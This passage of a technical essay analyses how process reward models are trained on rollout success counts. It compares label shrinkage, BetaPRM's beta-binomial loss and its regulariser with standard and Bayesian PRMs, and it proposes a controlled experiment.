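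Shrinking labels before training can still help when data are scarce, for example with a few hundred problems from a new field, where few prefixes resemble each other. It can also help when a developer makes many passes over a small dataset and the network starts to memorise individual labels, which brings G close to 1. Shrinking first is also more useful with a good target and very few rollouts, but good targets are rare. If each remaining step accounts for an equal share of the squared change in value, even an exact parent value has a κ of 16 only when 17 steps remain. The limit on G doesn't apply to labels that a developer uses directly to filter solutions or look for mistakes, because the network never averages them.

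Some of the bias is reversible. If every label has the same n and shrinks toward the same overall average, the developer can solve for p. For example, with w = 2/3 and a target of 0.6, a score of 0.40 means p = 0.30. Shrinkage of this kind therefore has little effect, good or bad.

When each label is shrunk toward its parent's, the PRM learns a weighted average of each step's value and the previous step's value. For the step 5x = 6x − 7, with w = 2/3, this average is 2/3 × 0.20 + 1/3 × 0.80 = 0.40. A developer could recover each value in turn by working from the start of the solution, but errors in the early scores would carry over into later values. To undo shrinkage toward the problem-level value, a developer needs the completer's success rate on every new problem, and may not have it if they are only running the PRM.

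### How BetaPRM trains on counts

BetaPRM outputs two numbers after each step, μ and κ. The mean, μ, is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when choosing between "Yes" and "No", as in a standard PRM. A small extra layer computes κ from the model's internal state, and a softplus function keeps it positive. Li and colleagues call κ the concentration, but it is the same quantity as the prior strength in the beta-binomial model. It starts at 4.

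Together, μ and κ define a beta distribution over the step value. Averaging the binomial probability of K over that distribution gives

P(K) = C(n, K) × B(K + κμ, n − K + κ(1 − μ)) / B(κμ, κ(1 − μ))

where B(a, b) is the beta function, the integral of x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1) from 0 to 1. The training loss is −log P(K), so the model does well when it gives a high probability to the count that the rollouts produced. For a prefix with μ = 0.80, the probabilities of two possible counts are:

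| κ | 6 of 8 succeed | 2 of 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.5% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 26.6% | 0.3% |

A high κ lowers the loss when the count agrees with μ and raises it sharply when it doesn't.

The count-based loss can also handle unequal numbers of rollouts. *From Static to Dynamic* varies the number from step to step but trains on K/n alone, which gives a label from few rollouts the same weight as one from many. Under the beta-binomial loss, a count's influence on μ is roughly proportional to n(κ + 1)/(n + κ). With κ = 4, a label from 32 rollouts has about a third more influence than one from 8, rather than four times as much, because extra rollouts from one prefix provide little information about similar prefixes.

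### Why one rollout per prefix is not enough

With n = 1, the formula for P(K) gives a success probability of κμ/κ = μ. Because κ cancels, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, so any value of κ fits the data equally well, no matter how many prefixes the dataset contains.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example about X-rays. A model predicts a 50% chance that a scan shows a bone that needs a cast. Perhaps every scan with that prediction is a toss-up, or perhaps half clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly don't. One doctor's opinion per scan gives the same even split either way. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors would disagree on half of the toss-ups and none of the clear cases.

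Two rollouts per prefix work the same way. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 2μ(1 − μ) × κ/(κ + 1), so the share of split pairs determines κ. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that k labels per input are enough to estimate the first k moments of the true probabilities (their mean, the mean of their squares and so on), and the first two moments determine a beta distribution. With 16 rollouts, a developer could also check whether a beta distribution fits.

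Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove the negative result for a broader class of models. When they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, with one outcome per example, the estimated beta parameters varied widely from run to run. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that learning epistemic uncertainty from single outcomes requires a prior, which influences the estimate.

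### What κ measures

A typical dataset contains only one count per prefix, even when that count comes from 16 rollouts. The count follows a binomial distribution with a fixed p, so the best κ would be infinite if the network predicted p exactly. A finite κ fits better only because the network gives similar outputs to prefixes with different step values. κ therefore measures how much step values vary among prefixes with similar outputs.

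In the earlier example, the network can't tell 5x = 6x − 14 from 5x = 6x − 7 and scores both at 0.80. That score averages values of 0.95 for 80% of the examples and 0.20 for the rest. The variance of these values is 0.09, so κ is 0.16/0.09 − 1 = 0.78. Once the network learns to distinguish the two lines, κ should rise for both, even though their labels are no less noisy.

The loss also has a small weakness. It is not linear in K, so the proof that errors in soft labels average out does not apply. If the step values in a group follow a beta distribution, the best μ is still their average. In this example, the step values are either 0.95 or 0.20, which is not a beta distribution, and with 8 rollouts the loss is smallest at μ = 0.79 and κ = 1.0. The resulting bias of 0.01 is much smaller than the bias from shrinking the labels first.

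Li and colleagues treat κ as a measure of how reliable a score is. This is reasonable for prefixes like those in the training data, because √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)) estimates the typical distance between the score and the step value. This estimate doesn't cover error from too little training data or from a new kind of problem. Jürgens and colleagues argue that estimates of that uncertainty should match how much a prediction would change if the developer retrained the model on a fresh sample, and the estimates from the methods they tested did not.

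After training, a developer can also use the two outputs to improve individual labels by combining them with a prefix's own count as (K + κμ)/(n + κ). For 5x = 6x − 7, with 2 successes in 8 rollouts, the values above give 0.31. The network's prediction takes the place of the one that small-area statisticians get from tax records. The model must not have trained on that prefix's count, or the same rollouts would enter the estimate twice.

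### The regulariser

Li and colleagues add a second term to the loss, averaged over steps:

0.05 × |μ − K/n| × κ

This term penalises a high κ when the mean μ differs from the observed success rate K/n. A *stop-gradient* holds μ constant when training computes updates from this term, so the term can change κ but not μ. Without the stop-gradient, the term would also pull μ toward K/n, and toward the median of the labels instead of their mean, because it uses absolute distance.

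The penalty term is never negative, so it can only push κ down, although Li and colleagues say it encourages a high κ when the mean and the count agree. Any upward push has to come from the likelihood. The penalty pushes κ down even when μ is perfect, because K/n still differs from μ by chance. If every prefix in a group had a value of exactly 0.5, labels from 16 rollouts would still be off by 0.10 on average. The likelihood alone would raise κ without limit, but the penalty would hold it at roughly 20. The model's predicted spread would then be about 0.11, even though the true spread is zero.

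Jürgens and colleagues found that a common group of regularisers has a similar effect. The penalty's strength sets a total amount of uncertainty, so comparing the uncertainty of two predictions is safer than taking either number literally.

### What the BetaPRM experiments found

Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM on version 1.1 of VisualPRM400K, with 16 rollouts per prefix, and compared it with a standard PRM trained on K/n with cross-entropy. They used four base models. They tested each PRM by having it choose among the same 16 candidate solutions for each problem in four benchmarks, and by having it classify steps that people had marked as right or wrong.

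| Base model | Correct answers, standard | Correct answers, BetaPRM | Gain (points) | Step F1, standard | Step F1, BetaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 36.5% | 37.7% | 1.29 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.7% | 37.2% | 1.46 | 60.7 | 61.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 33.3% | 36.7% | 3.37 | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2% | 37.8% | 2.66 | 62.2 | 62.9 |

BetaPRM chose more correct answers with every base model, but this doesn't show that its means are more accurate. The standard PRM ranks solutions by their average score, while BetaPRM also subtracts a penalty for each solution's share of highly uncertain steps. The size of the penalty and the cut-off for "highly uncertain" come from a grid of 15 combinations, whereas the standard PRM has nothing to tune. Li and colleagues don't report BetaPRM's results when it ranks solutions by μ alone, so the gain could come from better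 means, the uncertainty penalty or the tuning.

The step test has the same problem, because BetaPRM's score there is μ minus half its estimated standard deviation. The two kinds of PRM scored about the same. PRMs trained on hard labels in Li and colleagues' earlier study of training data did better than both, scoring just over 65 on the same test with the last two base models in the table. Modelling the sampling noise did not close the gap between soft and hard labels, so noise is probably not the main reason for it.

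Removing the regulariser lowered InternVL2.5-8B's average accuracy from 36.65% to 35.63%. Accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, but the drops were small. Judging by the score increments, the OlympiadBench and MathVision test sets have about 150 and 300 problems, so the drops there amount to two and three problems, respectively.

#### Saving tokens with the uncertainty estimate

Li and colleagues also use κ to decide how many candidate solutions to generate. Their method, *Adaptive Computation Allocation*, starts with four. It stops if the best candidate's score, minus a margin, is higher than every other candidate's score plus a margin. Otherwise it takes the most promising of the other candidates, cuts it off at the first step that looks bad (or at the most uncertain step if none does), and generates four new endings. It continues up to a maximum of 16 candidates. The margin is 0.3 times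 the average standard deviation of the steps, much narrower than a 95% interval.

With two base models, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.0 points on each benchmark. Early stopping seems to account for the higher accuracy. Without it, the method saved 6% to 18% of tokens, but accuracy fell on six of the eight tests and did not change on the other two. Li and colleagues suggest that extra candidates can lead an imperfect selector to choose wrongly.

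They also tried the method with a standard PRM, using √(μ(1 − μ)) as the uncertainty, which is what BetaPRM's formula gives when κ is zero. Accuracy was 0.7 to 3.6 points lower than with BetaPRM on all eight tests. The comparison replaces the whole reward model, including its means, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of learning κ either.

### The closest comparison so far

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared BetaPRM with a standard PRM in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, using both as baselines for their own method. They trained both on the same counts from VisualPRM400K, using InternVL3-8B and three random seeds. They measured the squared difference between each PRM's score and the success rate of 16 fresh rollouts, for 1,000 prefixes from each of four benchmarks.

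| Measure | Standard PRM | BetaPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference from success rates | 0.209 | 0.225 |
| Correct answers, best of 16 | 54.96% | 55.65% |
| F1 on human step labels | 59.8 | 60.8 |

BetaPRM's scores were further from the measured success rates, including when another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced the test rollouts. Its advantage is nearly four standard errors on human labels but less than two in choosing answers. Qiao and colleagues worked from BetaPRM's official code, so the uncertainty penalty may also have affected the choice of answers.

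The squared differences are too large for sampling noise to be the main cause. Noise in the reference rates contributes at most 0.016, and more than 90% of each total comes from scores that are too high. The training labels came from InternVL2.5 models and the test rollouts from InternVL3-8B, so the "correct" value of a prefix changed between training and testing. The test problems were also different. The comparison is therefore a weak test of how well each loss handles sampling error.

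BayesianPRM, Qiao and colleagues' own method, trains 20 scoring layers on one shared network, gives more weight to those that best predict held-out counts, and then shifts weight toward the lower scores. Its mean squared difference was 0.173, but fell to 0.123 when InternVL3-8B relabelled the held-out fifth of the data. Changing the completer therefore lowered it by about three times the gap between BetaPRM and the standard PRM.

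### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared raw, shrunk and count-based training on the same rollouts. Ding and colleagues and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tested repaired labels against unrepaired ones, but their repairs mainly target the completer's mistakes. ComMCS does target sampling error, but it borrows from the next step, which adds almost no bias. A direct comparison would need at least four versions of one dataset:

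| Version | Training target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | K/n | cross-entropy |
| Problem-shrunk | K/n moved toward the problem-level value | cross-entropy |
| Parent-shrunk | K/n moved toward the parent's label | cross-entropy |
| Counts | K and n | beta-binomial |

The same completer should write the solutions and run the rollouts, and the developer should not select solutions by their answers. Otherwise the parent and problem-level values would be biased targets for shrinkage. The developer should estimate κ separately for each position in the solution, and should add a fifth row for hard labels because they do well on human step labels.

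Sixteen rollouts per prefix are enough to study smaller numbers too, because drawing 8 of the 16 at random is equivalent to running only 8. The experiment should also vary the number of problems and training passes, since shrinking labels before training should help only when the network pools very few labels.

For the main test, the developer would use the same completer to run 256 rollouts from each of 1,000 prefixes of held-out problems. That is 256,000 rollouts, about 0.5% of the number used to produce VisualPRM400K's labels. The developer needs many rollouts per prefix to check κ and the changes between neighbouring steps, but far fewer to compare average errors, because noise in the reference rates adds the same amount to every version's expected squared error.

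BetaPRM should be scored on μ alone and again with its uncertainty penalty. Because shrinkage moves the scores, testing against human step labels requires a different cut-off for each version, chosen on separate data. Measuring how often each PRM finds the first wrong step would show whether shrinkage toward the parent hides mistakes.

The number of training runs matters as much as the number of rollouts. In Qiao and colleagues' results, F1 on human labels varied by about 0.3 points between seeds, so three runs per version could detect a half-point difference. Average best-of-16 accuracy varied by about 0.5 points, assuming the benchmarks vary independently, so detecting the same difference would take eight runs per version. They reported that each run took 20 hours on four H100 processors, so training four versions with eight seeds each would take 2,560 processor-hours.

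If the averaging argument is right, models trained on raw labels and on counts should predict success rates about equally well on the full dataset, and both should do better than models trained on shrunk labels. Shrunk labels should give better predictions only on the smallest subsets or after many passes over the same labels.
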